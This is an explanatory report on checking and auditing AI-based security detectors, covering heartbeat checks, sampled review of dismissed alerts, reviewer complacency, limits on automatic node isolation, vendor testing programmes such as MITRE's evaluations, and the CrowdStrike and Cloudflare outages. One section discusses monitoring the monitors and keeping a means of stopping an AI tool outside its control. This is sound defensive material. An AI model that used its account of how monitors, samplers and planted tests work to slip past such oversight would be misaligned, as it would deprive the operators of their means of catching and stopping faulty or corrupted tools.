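Heartbeat checks take the fewest resources. Each sensor sends a short message about once a minute, and a separate program raises an alarm when one fails to arrive. That program needs a list of the machines that should have sensors, and the list must come from a source other than the security tool. Otherwise the program will miss a new node that never had a sensor. A heartbeat shows that the sensor is running, but not that it is collecting anything, so the program should also count records. If a training node normally sends 50,000 records an hour and now sends 200, something is wrong even though its heartbeat is regular.

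Customers can test the rest of the route from sensor to analyst with harmless events whose correct classification is known. Antivirus vendors have long agreed to detect one harmless text file, the EICAR test file, as if it were a virus. A customer can place it on a machine and measure how long the alert takes to reach somebody. But a product can recognise that file with a fixed rule, so this is a poor test of the model itself.

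The staged anomalies that Rhode recommends to buyers test the model itself. She advises including harmless ones and repeating the tests on a schedule after installation. For example, staff on a training cluster might copy a large file of random numbers from the weight store to an approved but unusual destination. She also recommends giving the product garbage input, to see how it handles truly new data, and checking that detection still works when the product is offline. Staff should vary the events, because analysts soon learn to recognise a test that runs at the same time every week.

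After each update, the customer can rerun a frozen reference set, which is a fixed collection of events with known labels, and should compare the results event by event. Suppose the set contains 2,000 attacks, of which the old version caught 1,900 and the new one catches 1,910. The new version may catch 50 attacks that the old one missed but miss 40 that the old one caught, and all 40 may be of the same type.

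To detect drift, Rhode suggests keeping an offline copy of the product, blocking its updates for a time and continuing to test it on new data. A frozen test set can't do this because its contents don't change. Using both tests makes it possible to separate changes in the tool from changes in the data it encounters.

| | Frozen reference set | Newly collected events |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, updates blocked | The score should stay the same; if it moves, the test itself has a fault | A falling score indicates drift |
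| Current version | A changed score shows the effect of the vendor's update | The score shows how well the tool protects the customer now |

A customer can't keep an old copy of a product that runs only in the vendor's cloud. The customer also has to keep the reference set from the vendor. If an agent uploads suspicious files for analysis, it may upload the reference files too, and the product's next version may recognise them individually.

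A simple rule-based detector running alongside the model gives a continuous comparison. The rule can be crude as long as it stays the same. Suppose that in January the model flagged 95 of every 100 confirmed attacks that the rule caught, and in June it flagged 75. Since the rule is unchanged, the model, its data or the attacks must have changed, and analysts can examine the cases where the two detectors disagree to find out which. The comparison can't reveal attacks that both detectors miss.

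This arrangement would suit many practitioners. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* and found that they generally wanted machine-learning tools to work alongside rules, not replace them. They found machine-learning output hard to reason about, but did not always find rules easier to interpret.

### What a clean sample of dismissed alerts proves

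The remaining check is to properly investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. For example, a company that dismisses 100,000 alerts in a month might review 1,000 of them and find no attack.

Let p be the share of dismissed alerts that are really attacks. The chance that one randomly chosen alert is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

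(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no attacks in a random sample of n dismissed alerts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the share that are attacks at about 3/n. With 1,000 reviews the bound is 0.3%, so as many as 300 of a month's 100,000 dismissed alerts may be attacks, though the true number may be zero. Finding one attack in the sample would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 470 attacks.

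At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 83 hours. Under the rule, lowering the bound to 10 attacks a month would take about 30,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours, though somewhat fewer would be enough in practice because the sample would be a large share of the whole. The company could instead combine a year of clean monthly samples to lower the bound to 25 attacks a month. This assumes the error rate stayed the same all year, but a silent update could easily have changed it. It may be more sensible to review every dismissed alert about the weight store and only a small sample of the others.

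The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only 70%, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n), and the company can't rule out as many as about 430 attacks.

Random review works for dismissed alerts but rarely finds attacks among events that never raised an alert. Even if the detector missed every attack in the network with 20 attacks in a million events, a random sample of 1,000 events would have only about a 2% chance of including one. The company therefore needs planted tests to estimate the miss rate.

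### Reviewers who stop reviewing

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that handle alerts. The survey confirmed that their tools raised false alarms at a high rate. The interviews showed that many of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected behaviour that had a legitimate explanation in that organisation. A better model would not necessarily remove such alarms, because the tool would need information about the organisation, such as the fact that a certain engineer moves large files every Friday.

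People may also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that this happens with reliable automation to both experts and novices, and that training does little to prevent it, though people's attention recovered when the automation's reliability varied. He also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. None of this research concerned alert triage, so it shows that the danger is plausible but does not measure how large it is.

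As safeguards, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the tool's verdict, and a manager can plant attacks in the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a tool with how often the tool is wrong. If an assistant wrongly closes 0.2% of alerts, a careful person who reviews 3,000 of its closures should overrule about six. The chance that those 3,000 contain no errors is about 1 in 400, so a reviewer who has overruled none of them has probably stopped checking.

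How analysts use language models may matter as much as how accurate the models are. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and other technical records, or help with their own writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves. This is reassuring, but the queries can't show whether the analysts checked the answers. An assistant with permission to close alerts would take over some of the decisions these analysts kept.

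Language models can be inconsistent as well as wrong. In tests by Ullah and colleagues, which Ghanem cites, GPT-4 changed its answer about whether code was vulnerable in roughly one case in six after trivial renaming, and in about one in four after unrelated library functions were added. Newer models may be steadier. A customer can check a model's consistency by resubmitting some dismissed alerts with the machine names changed and counting how many verdicts differ.

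Ghanem predicts that when a restricted tool takes many actions, reviewing a sample of them will catch more errors than requiring a person to approve each one, because people who approve hundreds of actions a day stop reading them. He has not tested this hypothesis.

### Letting a tool isolate a training node

Ghanem's five criteria, mentioned in the previous section, determine how much freedom a tool should have. He sets out four levels, from least to most: the tool only advises, acts once a person has approved the particular action, acts alone within limits a person has set in advance, or acts without supervision. He supports this rule with argument rather than experiment, so it is useful to test it on a concrete case. Suppose a detector reports that an intruder controls one machine in a training cluster, and the detector could cut that machine off.

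| Criterion | What it measures | Isolating a training node |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The harm if the action is wrong | High if the run stops whenever a node drops out |
| Reversibility | Whether and how quickly someone can undo it | Good, if staff have tested restarting from a saved copy |
| Time pressure | The time available, compared with the time a competent reviewer needs | High if weights are already leaving the cluster |
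| Checkability | Whether something independent of the tool can confirm its verdict | Partial: network records show a transfer but not its purpose |
| Exposure to adversaries | Whether an attacker can influence the tool's inputs | High, since an intruder creates some of the events it examines |

If the run uses 1,000 machines, saves its progress every hour and has no spare nodes, a mistaken isolation wastes an average of 500 machine-hours (half an hour on each machine), plus the time to restart. The lost work is expensive but can be redone, whereas stolen weights can't be recovered. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer out over a connection of ten gigabits a second. A reviewer at a desk who needs five minutes can stop most of the transfer, but one who takes 20 minutes to wake up and log in will be too late to stop any of it.

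Two parts of the rule apply to this node, and they conflict. One allows a tool to act alone within limits when the action is reversible and there is no time for review. The other restricts a tool to giving advice when its verdict is hard to check and either the consequences or the exposure to adversaries are high. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion. For a production machine, he permits automatic isolation if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it, and otherwise requires a person's approval.

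The company can avoid much of the conflict by automating a smaller action. The tool could block the node's outside connections while leaving the node in the training run, and the block could expire after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. A limit of, say, three nodes an hour would prevent a faulty update, or an attacker who deliberately triggers the detector, from cutting off the whole cluster. Only a person should be able to change these limits. Blocking outside connections would not stop an intruder from moving between nodes, so a person would still have to decide whether to isolate the node fully.

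### Whether every monitor needs a monitor

All these checks can fail. The heartbeat program can crash, the reference set can go out of date, and the reviewer can lose focus. If a model needs a monitor because it may be wrong, the monitor seems to need one for the same reason, and so on without end.

A check can be much simpler than the thing it checks. An engineer can read a 50-line heartbeat program, which checks that sensors are still reporting, in an afternoon and test it by switching off a sensor, but nobody can confirm that a trained model will catch an intruder by reading it. If the program also sends a message every morning, staff can tell that it has failed when the message doesn't arrive. A planted event tests the sensor, the model, the alert queue and the analyst together, so they don't each need a separate monitor.

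Another option is to check a security model against a different kind of tool. Ghanem points out that a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs does not share a language model's assumptions about what normal code looks like, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors. But such tools have limited coverage. Fuzzing, for example, can miss a data leak that doesn't crash the program. Even a mathematical proof that software is correct shows only that it meets its specification, given certain assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

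The reply therefore works for questions that a simple program can settle, such as whether a sensor is running, whether an update changed a verdict or whether an alert arrived. It doesn't work for deciding whether an unfamiliar pattern of log-ins is an attack, because the company needs the model for that question precisely because a simple program can't settle it.

For questions like that, the final monitor is a person, who can be wrong. Ghanem accepts this and gives people three tasks that he thinks no tool can take over: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for what it does, and stopping it. The means of stopping it must be outside the tool, because an attacker who has corrupted a model has also corrupted every check that relies on it. Planted attacks can measure how often the responsible person notices a problem, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to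 plant.

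## Auditing a security product from outside

A customer can use the checks in the previous section to see how a product behaves, but not to learn why it missed an attack, whether the vendor's accuracy figures are sound, or who can change the model. Answering those questions requires examining the product with at least some help from the vendor.

An audit is an examination by someone independent, against stated criteria, with enough access to find the answer. Independence means that the examiner gains nothing from a good result. The criteria must be set before testing starts, because otherwise the people in charge can choose pass marks that the product has already met. Rhode similarly recommends designing an evaluation before building the model, to guard against confirmation bias. The access needed depends on the question. Counting missed attacks requires only the product's alerts, while checking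 whether the vendor trained its model on a customer's files requires the training data.

### Exercises that resemble an audit

In a demonstration, the vendor chooses the attacks, settings and network, so a good result mainly shows that its engineers prepared well. A customer trial is better evidence because the customer is independent and uses its own network. But the customer usually sees only the product's outputs, and without a written pass mark, the trial tends to end in a general impression.

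A penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break into an organisation, tests its security products, their settings and its staff together. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two such exercises by the US government's cybersecurity agency. At both organisations the testers took control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions across a network. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. The exercises were useful to both organisations, but a buyer can't infer much about any product from them. The team that detected nothing may have had a worse detector, a good detector with poor settings, or analysts who overlooked its alerts.

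Compliance certificates come closer to an audit because an independent examiner applies published criteria, but those criteria mostly concern how the vendor runs its company.

| Document | What the examiner attests | What stays unexamined about the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm describes the vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, over availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months | Its error rates, its training data and how fast it decays |
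| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor runs a management system for information security: it assesses risks, selects controls and reviews them | Everything about its verdicts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor runs a management system for AI, with assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, and records of data and testing | Whether the tests were good and what the model scored in them |

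None of these sets a maximum miss rate, so a vendor could hold all three and sell a detector that misses half of all attacks. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may check that the vendor has a procedure for evaluating its models, but would not normally repeat the evaluation.

The certificates are still worth reading. A detector often runs as a privileged agent on every machine, so the vendor's controls over who can release an update matter to the customer as much as the model's accuracy. A SOC 2 report also lists the controls that failed the examiner's tests and those that the customer must supply. The customer should check the scope first, since the vendor decides which products and offices the examination covers.

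### What each level of access can support

The table orders access from least to most. Each level includes the ones above it, and the numbers are invented.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The product caught 58 of 61 staged attacks on this network | Why it missed the other three |
| Logs and version history | The version that passed is the one now running, and the vendor replaced the model four times last year | The vendor did not train the model on the test cases |
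| Test data and model documentation | The vendor's accuracy figure comes from recent data without duplicates | The documentation describes the model accurately |
| Weights, training data and update process | The model came from the documented data, and no single employee can release an update | The model will catch an attack unlike any in its data |

An auditor who sees only a product's outputs can't tell whether the model is responsible for a detection or a miss. Rhode points out that the model is usually one component of a much larger system, so a test of an opaque product also tests the hand-written rules and the vendor's human analysts. This matters little to a buyer who only wants to know whether the product catches attacks, but it matters a good deal to one who wants to predict what will happen when the attacks change, because rules and models fail in different ways.

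A buyer can obtain part of the third level without seeing any secrets. Rhode suggests asking the vendor for its full set of error rates, the kinds of false alarm it encounters, and the hashes (short fingerprints computed from files) of its malware samples. A buyer can compare these hashes with those of its own test files to find exact duplicates, though not near copies, without either side handing over a file. Rhode also describes checking whether customer data has entered the model by planting marked samples and later trying to recover them from the product, which she calls best practice but expensive.

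Even at the fourth level, an auditor who holds the weights can test the model as often as necessary and compare versions exactly, but still can't determine from the weights alone which attacks it will catch. The update process may be the most useful thing to examine at this level, since an auditor can follow an update from the engineer to the customer's machine and see who could have altered it on the way.

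An explanation from the vendor can sometimes take the place of access. *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and colleagues, 2019), a buyer's guide from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, compares the vendor to a car mechanic. The customer can test some repairs immediately by driving the car, but to judge whether it will last five more years, they need an explanation that a layperson can follow and that other mechanics could check. Spring and colleagues argue that research on explaining models mostly doesn't provide this kind of explanation. They compare it to a doctor scanning the mechanic's brain during the repair and reporting that his memory is healthy. They advise buyers to require vendors by contract to explain unexpected results, which seems sensible for any verdict that a customer can't quickly test.

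### How testing laboratories work

Few buyers have the resources to compare a dozen products themselves, so several laboratories do it for them. AV-TEST, in Germany, gives each product up to six points for protection, six for how little it slows the machine and six for how few false alarms it raises. It certifies products that score at least ten of the 18 points, so a certified product may not have scored high on protection.

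AV-Comparatives, in Austria, runs longer attacks against business products. Its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) put 14 products through 50 attack chains, from a phishing message to data theft. AV-Comparatives built some of the attack tools with AI assistance, and gave its highest award to the 11 products with a combined score of at least 92%. In a separate test, AV-Comparatives (2026) switched off blocking and recorded whether each stage of a 14-stage attack raised an alert or only left data for an analyst to find. The test also included harmless administrative work, to see how much noise the products made.

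AV-Comparatives does not name the three products that fell short in the first test, and it lists only the nine that earned a certificate in the second. A buyer whose product is missing from the list of nine can't tell whether it failed or never entered. The samples are also small for the claims vendors base on them. A product that stopped all 50 attacks could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6% on attacks of that kind, and attackers can use other kinds.

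The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both laboratories and vendors, publishes a standard for testing security products fairly. A laboratory that follows it announces its plan in advance, notifies the vendors whose products it will test, discloses who is funding the work and lets the vendors comment. AMTSO then reports whether the test complied. The standard reduces the risk that a laboratory will misconfigure a product or test it without warning a vendor that did not pay. But compliance covers only the procedure, so a test can comply fully with attacks that no intruder would bother to use.

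### MITRE's 2025 round

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the best-known public evaluation. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use, and each year its staff reproduce the methods of one or more known attack groups against products in a simulated network. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that vendors volunteer their products and work with MITRE's experts during the evaluation. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the evaluation as a collaboration, not a competition, with no scores, rankings or ratings.

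MITRE (2025) published the results of the latest completed round of its enterprise evaluation, which had 11 participants, on 10 December 2025. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access and then moves quickly through cloud services. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. According to Sophos, one of the participants, the first scenario had seven steps and 62 sub-steps across Windows, Linux and Amazon's cloud, and the second had nine steps and 28 sub-steps on Windows. This round was the first to include attacks on cloud infrastructure, so it is more relevant than earlier rounds to a company that serves models from rented machines.

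MITRE also tested whether products could block attacks. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by analysts at the market research firm Forrester, counts seven of these protection tests. One consisted entirely of harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker altered the trust settings between log-in systems, because the attack was too difficult to separate from legitimate administration. If the people who wrote the attack could not tell the two apart, a detector's verdict on similar activity deserves little confidence without an analyst who knows what the administrators were doing that day.

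In the detection tests, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful of alerts for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester attributes the difference largely to how products group related alerts into cases, and notes that the console might hide many of the less serious alerts. Even so, a customer who looked only at the share of steps detected would miss a large difference in its analysts' workload.

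Sophos advertises 100% detection of the 90 sub-steps in this round of MITRE's test, but a footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that MITRE announces months ahead which group it will imitate, that vendors configure their products for that group, and that they may adjust the settings during the test as long as MITRE labels the results accordingly. A detection that appears only after such a change shows that the vendor can make the product detect an attack the vendor already knows about. Customers facing an unannounced attacker need the result from before the change.

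Because MITRE publishes raw results without a score, vendors calculate their own. In 2021 a single attack step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%. Techzine says that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting steps that their products had recorded without raising an alert. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that a vendor claiming 100% has probably presented its results selectively, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a contest.

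MITRE's reluctance to rank products is defensible, since a company that needs few false alarms and one that needs cloud coverage should choose differently. But Forrester finds that many practitioners struggle to interpret the data, and they may rely on the vendors' summaries instead.

### The withdrawals of 2025

The number of participants in the MITRE evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced its withdrawal on 13 June 2025, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on 12 September. Their reasons were similar. Microsoft wanted its resources for its internal security programme and new products, SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on its platform, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) was adjusting the focus of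 its engineering and testing.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part required a lot of staff time, that MITRE makes the test harder each year and might have gone too far, and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed to the new cloud tests and to MITRE's decision in 2024 to start recording alert volume. An engineering director at CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater", although the company took part in 2025.

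A further reason may have been the risk of spoiling a good record. Palo Alto Networks said that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds without changing its configuration, and it could not improve on that result in a harder test. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much this mattered, but a vendor that expects to do badly can stay out of any voluntary test, which is a weakness of such tests.

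*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of the three companies, Palo Alto Networks, has since joined PIVOT, a six-month programme that the British laboratory SE Labs announced on 15 September 2026. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos have also joined. Palo Alto Networks also earned certificates in both of the 2026 tests by AV-Comparatives, so it has not given up outside testing. The other two companies, Microsoft and SentinelOne, were not among the PIVOT participants named at the launch.

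SE Labs' testers began imitating state-backed and criminal groups in July 2026 and expect to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. They follow each attack to its end so they can distinguish a product that stopped the intruder early from one that raised an alert while the intruder carried on. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication.

MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 and is continuing its evaluations. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round.

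### Who pays and who may publish

Most testing laboratories earn much of their income from the vendors they test, who pay for entry, detailed feedback and the right to display an award. This money is more likely to influence which results the laboratories publish than to make them falsify results, since an award that every product received would soon be worthless. Vendors are more willing to pay for a test if a failure stays private, but buyers then see a list of successes without knowing how many failures were left out.

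Software licences can also keep failures private, since some forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. People call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose measurements annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, then the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that banned reviews without the company's permission, but similar terms remain common.

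In 2017 CrowdStrike asked a US court to block the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product, arguing among other things that the firm had breached its licence terms. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published the results. When the two settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the results and acknowledged that its test had been incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly. Vendors therefore have reason to want a chance to correct mistakes before publication. A right to comment, as in AMTSO's standard, gives them that chance without letting them block publication. A buyer can ask for the same arrangement in its contract, along with permission to share the results with other customers.

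### A worked audit plan for a model-serving cluster

Suppose a company serves a language model from 400 machines, each running the same detector, and the cluster produces 2,000,000 events a day. Spring and colleagues list seven questions for a buyer. The company's managers should ask themselves the first and last, and ask the supplier the other five.

| Question in the 2019 guide | Answer for this cluster |
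|---|---|
| What is your topic of interest? | Whether anyone is copying the weights out, changing the gateway's screening, running unauthorised programs or installing altered software |
| What information will help? | Program, network and log-in records from all 400 machines, and a list of approved transfers |
| How will the tool address the topic? | It raises an alert within ten minutes that names the machine, the account and the reason |
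| How will you protect the tool against attack? | The vendor explains its defences against known classes of attack, and staff test whether they notice a stopped agent |
| How will you find unintended effects? | Auditors check whether the agent sends users' prompts to the vendor and how much it slows replies |
| Can you evaluate it adequately, accounting for errors? | The tests below |
| What alternatives have you considered? | A second product and a few hand-written rules take the same tests |

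The first answer is deliberately narrow. Spring and colleagues reject "find unusual behavior" as a topic because nobody could tell whether the tool had succeeded. The second answer includes approved transfers because copying the weights to 400 machines is routine on release day but alarming on any other day.

An outside firm, paid by the buyer and not by the vendor, then runs the tests. It needs the product's outputs and version history.

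| Part | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Four scenarios, one for each part of the topic, with 61 varied runs of each | At most two misses in any scenario |
| Harmless workload | Fourteen days of normal service, including two model releases, a sudden rise in traffic and a repair at night | At most 20 false alarms a day on average, and no legitimate action blocked |
| Speed | The same traffic with and without the detector | The slowest 1% of replies take at most 2% longer |
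| Failure | Auditors cut the connection to the vendor and stop the agent on ten machines | Staff learn of both within five minutes, and the cluster keeps serving |

The number 61 comes from the binomial distribution. If the detector's true miss rate for a scenario were 10%, the chance of two or fewer misses in 61 runs would be just under 5%. A pass is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 10%. The company could get equally strong evidence from 29 runs by allowing no misses, but good products would fail more often. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass the shorter test 56% of the time and the longer one 88%.

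It would pass all four of the longer tests only 59% of the time, so the plan should allow one repeat of a failed scenario after the vendor has made corrections. More repeats would let poor products through, since even with two attempts, a detector that misses 10% has almost a 10% chance of passing a given scenario.

These calculations assume the runs are independent. If the auditors repeated an identical attack 61 times, the detector would probably produce the same result every time, and the auditors would learn about only one case. They should vary the machine, the account, the time of day and the amount of data, and use a decoy file in place of the real weights. At 20 minutes each, the 244 runs take about 81 hours of staff time.

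The company shouldn't base the scenarios only on its past incidents. It knows only about the intrusions that somebody detected, so a test built from them would favour a detector that resembles the old one. Spring and colleagues compare this error to the wartime study of aircraft armour, in which only the planes that had survived could be inspected. The auditors should base some scenarios on the layout of the cluster instead, and keep them from the vendor until the test is over.

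Twenty false alarms a day in 2,000,000 daily events is a false positive rate of 0.001%. At five minutes each, they would take an analyst 100 minutes a day. Any estimate of the workload has to account for model releases, because false alarms tend to arrive in bursts. There might be three a day during two weeks without a release, and then a single release could cause 300.

The company should repeat the full audit every year, and sooner if the vendor replaces the model, if the company changes its serving software or hardware, or if a real attack gets through. After smaller updates, it can run ten attacks from each scenario and order a full audit if the detector misses two or more from any one scenario. If the miss rate for a scenario had risen to 30%, this short test would trigger the audit 85% of the time. If the rate had risen only from 2% to 10%, the test would trigger it about 26% of the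 time, so the annual audit is still necessary.

### Secrecy and weekly changes

Vendors object that giving auditors access could help attackers, since someone who knows what a detector looks for can try to avoid it. They also regard their models as valuable intellectual property. These are good reasons not to publish the weights or the detection rules, but weak reasons to refuse a test that uses only outputs, which any paying customer can see, or to withhold a version history.

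For deeper access, auditors can sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the vendor's premises and publish the error counts without the methods. PIVOT will show its evidence to outside analysts in a similar way. The buyer then has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see, so who chose and paid the auditor matters more than usual.

Vendors also point out that their products change every week, so any audit is out of date by the time it appears. PIVOT's results will arrive about three months after its testing ends, by which time a product with weekly updates will have changed a dozen times. Running the short test above automatically after each update answers much of this objection. Auditing the update process also helps, because it changes less often than the model. Spring and colleagues also ask how long the vendor would need to respond once an attacker had learned to defeat the tool.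 If the vendor takes three months to counter a week of an attacker's work, frequent small updates offer little reassurance.

Re-testing by version works only if the customer knows which version it has, so the contract should require a version number in every alert.

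## How security products themselves cause outages and intrusions

A security product can do well in the detection audits described in the previous section and still damage the systems it protects. It needs deep access and rapid updates to stop attacks, but these can also cause outages or expose the systems to intruders. For example, a scanner that finds passwords left in code can also leak them.

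How much harm a security product can do depends on its access, meaning what it can read, change or stop on a single system, and its reach, meaning how many systems one update or one stolen account can affect. With enough of both, a small mistake can cause an outage of the protected systems, and one stolen account can lead to intrusions at thousands of organisations.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells an agent called Falcon that runs partly in the Windows kernel. It loads early in start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the agent receives new detection logic. Trained models come with new versions of the agent. Between versions, the company sends content updates containing patterns its engineers wrote to describe suspicious behaviour.

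Each pattern fills in a template, a list of fields built into the agent. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months, because every test and every early pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the agent never tried to read the missing value.

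On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. A validation program checked the patterns against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' machines, the agent looked for the 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory past its end. This error might crash only the program itself in ordinary software, but the agent runs in the kernel, where the error stops the whole operating system. The agent loaded again each time a machine restarted, so many machines crashed repeatedly.

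CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. *Uncertainty in Security* (Dekker, 2025) puts the number of crashed machines at about 8.5 million. Withdrawing the file did not repair them, because a machine that couldn't finish starting couldn't download the correction. Staff often had to start machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes, the number of Windows agents online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

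CrowdStrike, which Delta Air Lines and others later sued, listed six findings and a correction for each.

| Finding | Correction |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values when engineers built the agent | The build tools have made this comparison since 27 July 2024 |
| The agent did not check whether a value existed before reading it | CrowdStrike added the check on 25 July and prepared it for older versions |
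| The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in field 21 | Tests now put a specific value in every field |
| The validation program assumed that the agent supplied 21 values | The program rejects patterns that use more fields than the agent supplies |
| CrowdStrike tested the template with one sample pattern, not with each new pattern | Every new pattern goes through testing |
| The update went to all customers at once | Updates go to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them |

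Any of the first five corrections would probably have prevented the crash. Staged deployment would only have limited it, but would also have limited the damage from a mistake nobody had thought to test for. Microsoft's certification programme was no substitute because it tests each version of the agent with the content files that exist at the time, so customers were running a certified agent with content that had never been part of the certification.

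The patterns involved in this failure were hand-written heuristics, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from its AI detection, and no model made a wrong prediction. CrowdStrike delivered its trained models by the slower, more thoroughly tested route. But an AI-based security tool that runs in the kernel and takes frequent updates could fail in the same way.

The direct effect on AI services was probably small, because the file crashed only Windows machines and most training clusters run Linux. If an equivalent fault in a Linux agent crashed all 1,000 machines in a cluster, and each needed 15 minutes of manual work, ten engineers would take 25 hours to restore them.

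Microsoft has since changed both Windows and its rules for security vendors. In 2025 it began requiring members of its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also began to offer them a way to run their products outside the kernel, and added a Windows recovery feature that can download a fix when a machine fails to start. CrowdStrike had said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

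### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors. Each request passes through its proxy, software that applies the website owner's security rules before forwarding the request. One module in the proxy contains a machine-learning model that produces bot scores. The model needs a file listing the features it uses. Cloudflare (2025) says it regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

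At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file to get finer control over who could run which queries. The change also made a second set of tables visible to the query that lists the features. That query did not specify which set to use, so it began returning duplicates, and the file roughly doubled in size.

The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, while the model normally used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200. Cloudflare does not explain how it exceeded that number, since doubling 60 would give only about 120. The code that loaded the file could not handle one over the limit, and the newest version of the proxy crashed.

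Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors for customers at 11:28, which agrees with outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers needed about two hours to identify the file as the cause. They stopped its distribution, inserted an older copy and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019, when a faulty rule in its web firewall also took down much of its network.

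Part of the delay arose because Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook the failure for another of the very large flooding attacks the company had recently faced. The suspicion was reasonable, because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. It did so because the engineers were updating the database gradually, and whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also happened to go down at the same time.

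The newer proxy failed closed, so the sites of customers using it returned error pages. The older proxy kept forwarding requests but gave every one a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots on Cloudflare's scale, so customers who blocked bots began blocking people, while those whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing. This failure was neither open nor closed, because the proxy kept assigning scores, all of them wrong. It would have been safer to mark the score as missing and let each customer decide in advance how to treat such requests.

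Many customers also could not switch the protection off. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from programs, so when Turnstile failed, anyone who was not already logged in could not reach their settings. This happened from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30 when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. Cloudflare Access, which controls employees' access to their companies' internal applications, also rejected most new logins.

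ChatGPT was among the affected services, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*, and press reports that day also listed Anthropic's Claude. Cloudflare's account mentions neither service. Nothing suggests that the language models failed. Requests failed at Cloudflare before reaching the companies' servers, so spare computing capacity behind the same proxy would not have helped.

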